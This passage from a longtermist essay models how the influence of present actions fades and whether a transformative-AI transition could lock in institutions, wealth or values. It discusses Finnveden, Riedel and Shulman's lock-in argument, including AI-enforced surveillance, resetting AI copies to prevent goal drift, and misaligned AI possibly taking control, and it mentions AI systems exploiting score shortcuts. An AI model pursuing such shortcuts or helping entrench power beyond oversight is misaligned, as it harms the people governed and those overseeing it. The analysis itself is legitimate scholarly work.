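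Suppose an effect fades at 1 percent a year, the transition comes in 10 years, a tenth of the remaining effect survives it, and the decay rate then falls to one in a million a year. The action produces about 9.5 effect-years before the transition. About 90 percent of the effect remains when the transition comes, and about 9 percent after it. That 9 percent lasts a million years on average, which adds about 90,000 effect-years.

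Hardly anyone could be certain that fading will slow so much. Suppose instead that the chance is only 1 percent, and that otherwise the effect keeps fading at 1 percent a year. The expected total after the transition is then about 900 effect-years, still almost 100 times the total before it.

Without a transition, the action would produce 100 effect-years. A transition that lets a tenth of the effect through and leaves the decay rate unchanged reduces this to about 19, because it removes as much of the effect as 230 years of ordinary fading would. But if the chance of the very low decay rate is above about 0.09 percent, the transition raises the expected total. In this model, the transition can therefore be both the most likely end of an action's influence and the source of nearly all its expected long-run effect.

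Tarsney's worry about tiny probabilities applies here in a milder form. If *q* is the chance that the whole effect survives, the probability that it survives into a world where effects fade very slowly is about one in 1,100. Someone who ignores chances below one in 1,000 would count only about 18 effect-years in total, and the long run would hardly matter. If the action has only a one in a million chance of succeeding, the combined probability falls to about one in a billion.

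### Which inputs drive the result

The next table starts from the version with a 1 percent chance of very slow fading and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Effect-years before the transition | Expected effect-years after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 910 |
| *q* is 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 9.5 | 91 |
| The chance of very slow fading is 0.1% instead of 1% | 9.5 | 100 |
| "Very slow" means 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in a million | 9.5 | 18 |
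| *d*₁ is 10% a year instead of 1% | 6.3 | 370 |
| *T* is 50 years instead of 10 | 39 | 610 |

The decay rate after the transition, *d*₂, matters most, as *r* does in Tarsney's models, because its plausible values differ by many orders of magnitude and the result is almost proportional to 1/*d*₂. Nobody has observed this rate. Economists can estimate *d*₁, the rate before the transition, from past reforms, but improving that estimate would change the total much less. In this model, a disagreement about long-run influence is therefore a disagreement about how well AI could preserve that influence and how much of it the transition would erase.

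Multiplying separate guesses for *q* and *d*₂ can also mislead, because the two may be linked. Fading might slow because a single group remakes all institutions and then protects them, in which case very little from before would survive. If *q* averages 0.1 but is only 0.01 in the cases where fading becomes very slow, the expected total after the transition falls from about 900 effect-years to about 100. The opposite link is also possible if the transition freezes existing institutions. The expected total depends mainly on the pass-through fraction in worlds where effects last, which could be far from the average over all worlds.

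The formula counts every year equally. If civilisation and the surviving effect both spread through the galaxy, later years would count for much more, as they do in the cubic model. Effect-years can also be bad, so a large total does not show whether the action was worth taking.

### When the transition might come

A transition in 10 years falls between the short and long forecasts current in late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

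The main reason for these dates is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive of their model forecasts. The size of that revision shows how quickly the evidence is changing and how uncertain their models are.

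The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier and the same chance of 2065 or later. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

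The panel also answered a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have had an impact on society at least comparable to agriculture's. So even people who expect AGI around 2050 see a transition within 15 years as a serious possibility.

The panel's dates may be too late. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that AI agents had found to one of those problems.

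But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The transition includes the reorganisation of society, so *T* could be considerably longer than the time until AI can do most work. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, today's institutions might shape events for some years after that.

The table below applies these dates to an effect that begins in 2026, with *q* still at 0.1 and the chance of very slow fading still at 1 percent.

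| Date of the transition | Expected effect-years afterwards if the effect fades at 1% a year | If it fades at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 910 |
| 2036 | 910 | 370 |
| 2050 | 790 | 91 |
| 2065 | 680 | 20 |
| 2100 | 480 | 0.6 |

If a reform's effect fades at 1 percent a year, delaying the transition from 2027 to 2065 reduces its long-run value by about a third, so the disagreement about dates hardly matters. An effect that fades at 10 percent a year loses about 98 percent of its value over the same delay, so whether it has any long-run value depends mainly on how soon the transition comes.

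Using an average date would hide this. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in 2027 or 2065. The average date is 2046, when an effect fading at 10 percent a year would be at about 14 percent of its original size. But averaged over the two possible dates, 46 percent of the effect reaches the transition, and nearly all of that comes from the early date. Investing in something short-lived for its long-run effects is therefore a bet on an early transition. An early date also leaves less time for effects to begin, since a programme that needs five years to change anything would come too late for a transition in 2027.

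### Screening off

The three-stage formula describes how much influence survives but not how it gets through. Probability theory can state precisely the claim that the past affects the future only through conditions at the transition. The conditions "screen off" an earlier action from later outcomes if someone who already knows the conditions could not predict the outcomes any better by learning about the action. Suppose AI enforces whatever constitution is in force at the transition, and only the text matters from then on. Then who campaigned for a clause and how narrowly it passed make no difference to later events.

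Screening off limits what the distant future can reveal about the past. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) between two things is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let *A* be the action, *C* the conditions at the transition and *F* the later outcomes. If *C* screens off *A* from *F*, then

*I*(*A*; *F*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*)

This is the data-processing inequality. In the proof, the information that *A* provides about *C* and *F* together equals *I*(*A*; *C*) plus whatever *F* adds once *C* is known. It also equals *I*(*A*; *F*) plus whatever *C* adds once *F* is known. Because *C* screens off *A* from *F*, *F* adds nothing once *C* is known. What *C* adds once *F* is known cannot be negative, so *I*(*A*; *F*) cannot be larger than *I*(*A*; *C*). *Fundamental Inequalities*, a set of notes on information theory, calls the middle variable the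 "bottleneck" because later steps can lose information about the starting point but cannot add any.

The referendums give a rough idea of the size of the loss. After a century, about 80 percent of narrow winners and 40 percent of narrow losers are in force. If the transition came then, knowing whether a law was in force would provide about 0.12 bits of information about how its vote went. Suppose that each law has a one in ten chance of carrying over, and that otherwise the new society decides without regard to what came before. The gap between winners and losers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4, and the information falls to about 0.001 bits. If there are several transitions, the same inequality applies at each one.

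The inequality limits how much information about past actions can survive, but it doesn't limit how much those actions can matter. Suppose a close vote in 2026 slightly changes the odds of which country leads in AI, and the leading country goes on to settle the galaxy. The settlers' institutions would contain almost no information about the vote, but the vote's expected effect on them could still be enormous. Similarly, the stakes in Tarsney's model can be very high even when *p* is tiny.

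Screening off fails if an action can affect the future in a way that the description of the conditions leaves out. Tarsney gives the trivial example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will probably still be in a million years. On the narrow reading of "conditions", the object bypasses them, as the regional language did. On the broad reading, screening off holds almost by definition.

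It can also fail without any such route, if an action and later events have a common cause. A generous society may be more likely to fund a charity in 2026 and more likely to treat digital minds well in 2100. Knowing about the charity would help predict the treatment of digital minds, even if the charity had no influence on it. A correlation between an action and events after the transition therefore does not prove that the action's influence lasted through the transition.

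A subtler failure can happen even when an action affects the future only through the conditions in question. Xie's lecture notes on information theory give the example of two independent coin tosses. Someone who sees one coin learns nothing about the other, but if they also know that exactly one landed heads, they can work out the other. Similarly, a treaty on AI might depend on both an earlier campaign and how much governments trust each other. If the treaty is in force even though nobody campaigned for it, trust was probably high, and high trust may keep improving relations after the transition. Someone who knows about the treaty can therefore predict later events better if they also know that there was no campaign. The conditions would have to include the trust as well as the treaty to screen off the campaign.

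## Why effects might stop fading after the transition

The effects of earlier actions fade because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, subjects rebel, neighbours invade, inventions shift power to new groups, and droughts or plagues disrupt societies. If advanced AI removed these causes of change, effects would fade more slowly after the transition.

The transition would have to remove nearly all the causes of fading, because their yearly risks add up. If six causes contributed equally to a decay rate of 1 percent a year, removing five of them would lengthen the half-life only from 69 years to about 400. The rate could not fall to one in a million a year if even one cause of that size remained.

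### What has kept societies changing

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies as they were forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asks why none of them managed it. One reason is that rulers die, and although they can pass power to children or allies, a lot changes in the handover. Digital people (minds that run on computers) would not have to age or die, and better medicine might end ageing in humans too.

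Leaders' deaths may cause less political change than it seems, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites conflicting evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.

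Values also change because each generation replaces the last without copying its values exactly. Karnofsky suggests that digital people who never died could soon use up whatever space and resources they had, leaving little room for newcomers. If they did create new minds, they might be able to choose those minds' values.

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and officials join in or stand aside, and others because the rebels overpower those who still defend the state. A regime served by AI systems that shared its goals would not have to fear defections, and with enough such systems it could defeat any rebels. It could also monitor much more of what its subjects did.

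Foreign competition has ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also cause change without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would remove these pressures, and so might a single power far ahead of all others.

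New technologies can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people or their AI systems have invented every major technology.

Natural shocks are probably the easiest cause of fading to remove. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because dust could block sunlight for years and destroy the food supply. An AI civilisation would need electricity rather than food, and could get it from nuclear power. Foreign competition is much harder to remove, because one rival has to win or all of them have to agree to stop competing.

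### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that well-resourced actors could then, though perhaps not immediately, build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. These actors would have to preserve the goal without error, keep the institution faithful to it, and stop anyone or anything from destroying the institution.

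Writing preserves goals poorly. People can still read the Bible, but they cannot ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time learning exactly what an institution's founders meant.

Digital storage makes it possible to keep many copies of such a mind, compare them, and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong by the next yearly check. With three copies, the majority is wrong for about three bits in a million each year. With 21 copies, a file of a trillion bits has about a one in three million chance of any error in a billion years. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently, so they must be stored far enough apart that a meteorite hitting one data centre doesn't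 destroy the others. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

Perfect storage is not enough to keep an institution faithful to its goals. An AI system has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning might change its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions that experience can alter. If AI systems are similar, their goals could shift even with every computer working correctly.

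Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe several safeguards. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways, and see whether they agree. It could often reset its AI workers to a tested state, and have copies with less exposure to new ideas supervise those with more. If some argument still changed the copies' minds, the institution could keep them away from it. An extremely cautious institution might halt philosophy and technological progress.

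All this requires aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the problem, since AI at roughly human level would be enough and its goals would not have to match its makers' exactly. A dominant institution could also forbid competing AI to give itself time for slow and expensive checks. If people fail to solve even this version, misaligned AI would probably take control, and ordinary human politics would still not return.

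The last part of the argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is around one in 10,000 this century, or about one in a million a year. The risk to an AI civilisation should be lower.

Human opponents are a greater danger, but the institution could afford to watch them. In 2022, computing power that probably equalled or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, using AI to watch everyone day and night would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, and the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to found a civilisation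 elsewhere. The main uncertainty is hacking, because a single attack might cripple a highly centralised world.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up growth and progress. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they are more confident that the probability is at least 20 percent. The weakest part of their argument is the claim that goals could be kept fixed. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

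They do not estimate how likely lock-in is or claim that the far future depends heavily on early choices. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar views about what is good after thinking long enough. If views did converge this way, the future could be extremely stable and still depend little on what people do now.

Finnveden and colleagues also say that stability might arise by default if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, aligned AI became cheap, and AI systems with different goals were equally good at gaining power. They describe an elaborate institution to show that stability is possible, so even if its details are flawed, there may be easier ways to achieve stability.

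### Other ways to keep things fixed

MacAskill's essay for Forethought builds on this argument. Suppose a dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent. It could train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and design all police and military AI to obey it. It could then keep copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

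A country could do this without ruling the world, and its constitution could last as long as the country kept its share of power. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a country might bind itself alone. It could, for example, commit irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it.

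Some mechanisms in the Forethought essay work through people rather than institutions. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who did not want to live on could design successors with the same values. Rulers would not need to watch a population designed to support them, since nobody in it would want to rebel.

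Values could also stop changing without a dictatorship if people can design their successors. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who choose their children's moral views could end that progress without intending to.

People might also modify their own beliefs and preferences. A believer could choose to make their faith immune to evidence, and others might do something similar under social pressure to prove their loyalty. Such a change is hard to reverse if the modified person wants to keep their new preferences.

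These technologies could also speed up change. People who can edit their own tastes may experiment with them, and designers of new minds may compete to produce something different. Self-modification slows fading only if enough powerful people use it to stay the same and don't lose their power to others who keep adapting.

The remaining mechanisms reduce disruption from outside. Besides technological maturity and the concentration of power, MacAskill considers defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. If star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. An auction of star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever was most powerful. The race to claim star systems might start soon after AI speeds up technological progress. Sending small probes at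 nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century sums up how much he thinks such events will settle. Let *V* be the value of the future and *S* the state of the world in 2100. The variance as it looks today has two parts:

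Var(*V*) = Var(E[*V* | *S*]) + E[Var(*V* | *S*)]

Var(E[*V* | *S*]) measures how much the best possible forecast in 2100 could vary depending on the state of the world then. E[Var(*V* | *S*)] is the average uncertainty that would remain once that state was known. The one-third figure in MacAskill's estimate is the first term's share of the total variance.

This estimate is consistent with a one in three chance that everything becomes fixed this century and a two in three chance that nothing does. It is also consistent with some features of the world being certain to become fixed while others stay open. If the chance of very slow fading were one in three, rather than the 1 percent that the three-stage model assumed, the expected effect after the transition would rise from about 910 effect-years to about 30,000. If only some features became fixed, a constitution might last for a million years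 while a regional language in the same country died out within a century, and an action would gain the extra influence only by affecting a feature that became fixed.

### How much slower fading would have to be

Suppose again that an action's effect fades at 1 percent a year until a transition in 10 years, and that a tenth of what remains survives the transition. The table shows how much influence is left afterwards if one cause of change remains and wipes out the effect whenever it occurs.

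| Remaining cause of change | Decay rate per year | Effect-years after the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Rival aliens, on average after a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 90 million |
| Natural disasters, at today's risk to humanity | 1 in 1 million | 90,000 |
| An upheaval every 10,000 years on average | 1 in 10,000 | 900 |
| An upheaval every 1,000 years on average | 1 in 1,000 | 90 |
| Upheavals as frequent as now | 1 in 100 | 9 |

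Without a transition, the action would also produce about 90 effect-years after the tenth year, so the transition increases the action's influence only if the later decay rate falls below about one in 1,000. If an objection implies an upheaval every 10,000 years, long-run influence would be much smaller than Finnveden and colleagues' time spans suggest, but the premise that fading slows would still be true. If an objection implies that effects keep fading at around 1 percent a year, the premise would be false.

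Some objections make lock-in less likely without shortening it. These reduce the expected total only in proportion to the drop in probability, so to defeat the premise with them alone, a critic would have to show that lock-in is extremely unlikely.

The economist Robin Hanson notes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the word "forever", but it barely affects the argument about present actions, and Hanson's other objections matter much more.

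### Whether goals would stay fixed

Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within a lifetime. Software does not die of old age, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it tends to deteriorate. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

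Finnveden and colleagues do not rely on such a separation, because their safeguards are meant for AI whose values might drift. Human organisations also cannot restart their founders from a saved copy. Past organisations are therefore weak evidence about institutions that could, though nobody has shown that the safeguards would work for even a century.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how complex systems deteriorate as they adapt. Programmers add features to software haphazardly, so parts that were once separate come to depend on each other. Each further change then takes more work, until starting again is easier. Legal systems also become more tangled and harder to change. Empires rise and fall, and Hanson asks whether a world government would too.

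Evidence is mixed on whether institutions become more likely to collapse as they age. Older firms grow more slowly, but their chance of dying does not seem to rise with age. Hanson later cited a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that ancient states did decay with time. If the yearly risk of collapse rises as an institution ages, a constant decay rate is the wrong model, and stability in the first century would be weak evidence of stability in the ten-thousandth.

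An institution that reset its AI systems and refused to adapt might avoid this kind of rot, but its methods would become increasingly outdated. A dominant institution could perhaps survive that, because rigid organisations usually fall when more flexible rivals overtake them, and it would have no rivals. An institution with serious competitors would have to keep adapting, and its values might change as it did. Rot may therefore raise the decay rate only somewhat in a world with one dominant power, but could keep it near today's rate in a competitive world.

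A goal can also stay the same while its application changes. Suppose an AI system enforces a constitution that gives every person a vote, and digital minds then become common. The constitution's wording does not settle whether they count as persons. Whoever can afford the most copies might win every election if they do, and most minds might have no vote if they don't. Finnveden and colleagues would ask stored copies of the original mind, but they admit that the answer might still depend partly on how somebody briefed the copies.

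Campaigners who got the clause into the constitution would probably still have influenced the future, since a world where people argue over the clause differs from one that never had it. Their influence might last, but it would be harder to predict whether the clause helped. Reinterpretation is therefore more likely to reverse an effect than to end it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* gives a reason to expect that goals simple enough to fix in place will cause problems. The harder developers push an AI system to maximise one value, the more likely it is to exploit shortcuts that raise its measured score without giving users what they want. By the same logic, an AI system told to preserve democracy might protect elections that no longer decide anything. The paper also argues that an AI system with one overriding goal could never list everything that might get in its way, even if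 it used every particle in the universe to compute.

The warning about shortcuts is a good reason to doubt narrow goals. It applies less to a stored mind that understands why the founders chose the rule, though that mind would have to be well aligned. The argument about obstacles shows only that no institution can foresee every danger. Backups protect against many unforeseen dangers, and a decay rate of one in 10,000 a year does not require perfect foresight.

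### Whether anyone would want lock-in

Even if lock-in is feasible, it will happen only if somebody powerful wants it. Rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. MacAskill's examples in the Forethought essay include the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later, which shows how quickly a successor could undo a ruler's attempt at entrenchment.

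Leaders who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to hold on to power. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI could compress so much political and technological change into a few years that leaders would need unusual stability just to stay safe for an ordinary lifetime. Once they had achieved that stability, making it last much longer might take little extra effort. They could also start with a few decades of security and extend it later. A very rich society could devote resources to stability without giving up much else.

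Elected governments, by contrast, usually hope to improve people's lives rather than keep everything the same. Karnofsky replies that technology might eventually leave less to improve, and that societies that avoid lock-in keep getting new chances to choose it. A society that chooses lock-in even for a few years may never get out. If the chance of lock-in each year is fixed and above zero, it will happen eventually.

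Lock-in that comes long after the transition preserves little of the influence of present actions. Suppose an effect keeps fading at 1 percent a year after the transition, and lock-in has a constant chance of arriving each year. On average, the share of the effect that remains when lock-in arrives is the yearly chance of lock-in divided by the sum of that chance and the fading rate. If lock-in also has a 1 percent chance each year, about half of the influence that got through the transition remains. At 0.1 percent a year the share is about 9 percent, and at 0.01 percent it is about 1 percent. So reluctance to lock things in weakens the argument even if it only delays lock-in.

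People might also agree to keep the future open. Karnofsky considers a world of "true dynamism", which might need special measures to enforce diversity and prevent any group from taking over. Those measures would themselves be a lasting effect, but most other effects could keep fading. The attempt might fail, though. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect a long period of moral reflection by limiting competition could entrench its own values instead.

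### Whether rivals would remain

Karnofsky thinks that, of the causes of change, competition between societies is the one technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think that getting rival powers to agree is a larger obstacle to stability than the economic cost.

Competition could end if one party wins. Karnofsky suggests that whoever first automated science might gain the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress from a lead of only a few months. MacAskill also expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead if AI accelerates its own development. Hanson is sceptical of such sudden leaps and argues that MacAskill's case depends on them, because slower progress would leave many competitors in place. Finnveden and colleagues don't need a sudden leap, because they suppose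 that most of the major powers agree to create a joint institution. They think AI could help, since rivals could build systems that enforce a compromise. But they show only that such an institution could last, and give little reason to expect the powers to create it.

Competition might also end in a stalemate. The major powers could divide up the galaxy, or find that attacking a settled star system is never worthwhile. However, new weapons have often ended the defender's advantage, as they did with castles and trenches. A stalemate would be secure only if defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, and nobody knows whether it would.

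New inventions would be less of a threat to a single dominant power. Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that an invention would let a previously powerless group defeat an institution with vastly more AI systems. If such a defeat happened once in 10,000 years, the decay rate would be higher, but the premise would still hold. If several powers were close in strength, a new weapon or a faster kind of AI could overturn the order every few generations, much as new inventions do now.

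Space settlement could also create new rivals, since messages between distant stars take years or centuries and the settlements' goals might drift apart. Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry the same goals, protected by error correction, along with agreed procedures for settling disputes when settlements meet. Their reply holds only if the safeguards against drift work without supervision from home.

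Lasting competition could still lead to a predictable and very stable future. Karnofsky describes one in which the most ambitious and hard-working digital beings come to populate most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. But selection would produce that outcome whatever earlier generations did.

Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case that this may be the most important century, and he is far from confident about it. He thinks most of the case would hold without it, because this could still be the last chance to shape the handover from humans to digital people or AI. The argument about long-run influence depends more on lock-in. If serious rivals remain and keep overturning each other's arrangements, the effects of that handover will fade as well. Competition would also weaken the main defences against the other causes of change, since a power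 that must keep up with its rivals cannot freeze its technology or keep resetting its AI systems to an earlier state.

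## What can carry earlier influence through the transition

If effects fade more slowly after the transition, an action taken before it can have lasting influence by changing something that carries over. The main candidates are who holds power and wealth, which laws and treaties are in force, what values developers train into AI systems, and what people then alive believe. In the three-stage model, all of this is represented by one number, the pass-through fraction *q*, which is set at a tenth. In practice, *q* is the product of the chances of getting through several steps. If an influence has an even chance at each of three steps, its chance of getting through all of them is about one in eight. If the chance at any step is close to zero, *q* is too.

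### Who holds power

A present action can affect who governs a powerful country or runs a leading AI company when the transition comes. Voters do this directly, and officials do it by restricting exports of AI chips or making coups harder. The later world then depends on what the people in charge decide.

A change of government in 2028 might matter for the long run even if AI arrives after that government's term. MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", from the Forethought essay, explains why. Nobody today can fix anything in place for a million years, but a group could keep power far longer than it can now guarantee if each period in power gives it enough time to secure the next. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to find ways of staying for another 20 years, and use those 20 to secure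 a further 40.

The extent of their control can grow too. A group might secure its own position first and fix particular laws later, or the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in. MacAskill thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible.

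Much depends on what "very likely" means. The table assumes that each period is twice as long as the one before and that the group has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first 10 years.

| Time since the group took power | Chance it still rules if the risk stays at 10% per decade | If the risk stays at 10% per period | If the risk per period halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
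| 70 years | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 years | about 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years | practically zero | 17% | 81% |

With a steady 10 percent risk per period, the group has a fair chance of ruling for a thousand years, but it will eventually fall. To have a real chance of ruling indefinitely, it must also keep lowering the risk from one period to the next, as in the last column.

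Many rulers have managed the early steps and failed at a later one. Francisco Franco had 36 years as ruler of Spain to arrange his succession, but he had no way to bind the successor he chose, Juan Carlos. Juan Carlos helped dismantle the regime, and Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco's death. AI systems could give a ruler a way to bind successors, but only if the systems reliably kept the ruler's goals.

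Rulers who keep power may also change their minds. MacAskill grants that a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about what to do with it. He thinks this is less likely than in an open society, because nobody could press a dictator to defend their moral views. He also expects people who become dictators to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic than average. If he is right, an action that makes dictatorship slightly less likely also changes what kind of person is likely to shape the future.

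### Who holds wealth

Wealth could carry earlier influence through the transition because advanced AI would let money buy work that now depends on finding the right people. Money is a poor substitute for talent today. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Outstanding people are rare and hard for outsiders to identify, and many of them care about more than pay. With an outstanding AI system, an investor could pay to run more copies, so capital (assets such as data centres and factories, and the money to buy them) would turn into results much more easily.

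The same change would weaken most people's main source of influence. Workers can bargain because employers and governments need their labour, and newcomers can overtake rich incumbents by being better at something. If AI did all the work, people without capital could do neither. Large reductions in inequality seem mostly to have followed total wars, revolutions, state collapses and pandemics, so there is little reason to expect a peaceful one after the transition. On this argument, the ranking of people by wealth at the transition could become permanent, and changing who owns AI companies in 2026 could affect who has resources long afterwards.

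Money could still matter after the transition, because energy, land and star systems would still be limited, and prices are a common way of deciding who gets scarce things. Some critics reply that money will stop mattering once AI makes everything abundant, which could well be true of food and medicine. But even if everyone had a comfortable income, that would not necessarily give them any say over the future.

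A more serious objection is that property is only as secure as the government that protects it. Russian shareholders lost their companies after the revolution of 1917. Governments today have reasons to respect investors' claims, including the need to attract more investment, but a government whose AI systems could run the whole economy would have fewer. It might take the assets for its leaders, or tax them and share out the proceeds. Wealth would then carry influence through the transition only if its owners also had power, or if the powerful chose to respect their claims.

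Fortunes would also keep changing relative to one another even if property rights survived. A fortune growing at 12 percent a year would catch up with one ten times its size growing at 10 percent in about 128 years. An AI economy might grow much faster, and differences in growth could then overturn the original ranking within a few decades. In the long run, most wealth might belong to whoever reinvested the largest share, whatever they started with. The original distribution would last longer if owners used their money early to buy something that others could not take or outgrow, such as star systems, if those turn out to be easy to defend. Otherwise, the argument about capital supports an influence lasting decades or perhaps centuries, far less than longtermists need.

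### Laws, constitutions and treaties

A law passed today will probably still be in force if the transition comes soon, and it could then last much longer if people build AI systems to enforce it. But someone would have to choose to enforce it permanently, and there is no obvious reason to do that for most laws, such as parking rules or this year's tax rates.

Constitutions and treaties have better prospects. When events move quickly, people who need an agreement may fall back on a text they have already accepted, because writing a new one would reopen old disputes. Improving such a text before the transition could therefore matter, even if nobody involved was thinking about AI.

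A text can also survive after it has lost its effect. The Nazis never formally repealed Germany's Weimar constitution, but in 1933 they passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, and for 12 years the constitution hardly restrained them. AI systems that enforced the constitution might have prevented this, but only if somebody had put them in charge of the police and the army before 1933. A constitution is therefore most vulnerable just before AI enforcement begins, when whoever controls the most capable systems can still set it aside.

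The survival of a law can depend heavily on luck. MacAskill's suggestion that the values of the United States' founders might last depends on the country leading at the transition. In 1787 it had about 4 million people and no prospect of leading the world in anything like AI. Poland adopted a constitution in 1791 that also divided power between a legislature, an executive and courts. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken the whole country. Poland's reformers cannot have the same influence today mainly because they lived between these three powers.

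The founders' constitution may have helped the country grow rich and powerful, so their success may not have been all luck. But most of what put the United States in its present position was outside their control, including its land, its immigrants and two world wars that devastated its rivals. When they wrote the constitution, their chance of influencing the distant future in this way was at most the chance that their country would be among the leaders when lock-in became possible.

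Later Americans also chose which of the founders' values to keep, and they largely kept the ones they approved of. The original constitution protected slavery, for example, but those protections ended after the Civil War. Many other countries came to accept values similar to the ones that survived. If a Chinese-led or European-led order would also have included some of those values, the founders made less difference than the survival of their text suggests.

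Luck about which country leads still matters for people today, but less than it did for people in the past, because they can see that the United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI. If each has an even chance of leading and the leader imposes its own institutions, a reform in only one of them has at most a 50 percent chance of carrying over. A treaty between them could carry over whichever one leads. But the winner would have the least need to keep it, so the treaty would have to become hard to break before the outcome was clear.

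### The values of AI systems

People can also influence the later world through the AI systems that help run it. For example, they might persuade a company to train its current model to be more honest, but the systems that matter after the transition will probably be that model's distant successors. A trait can reach them if developers keep training for it, or if they train new models on text that older models wrote.

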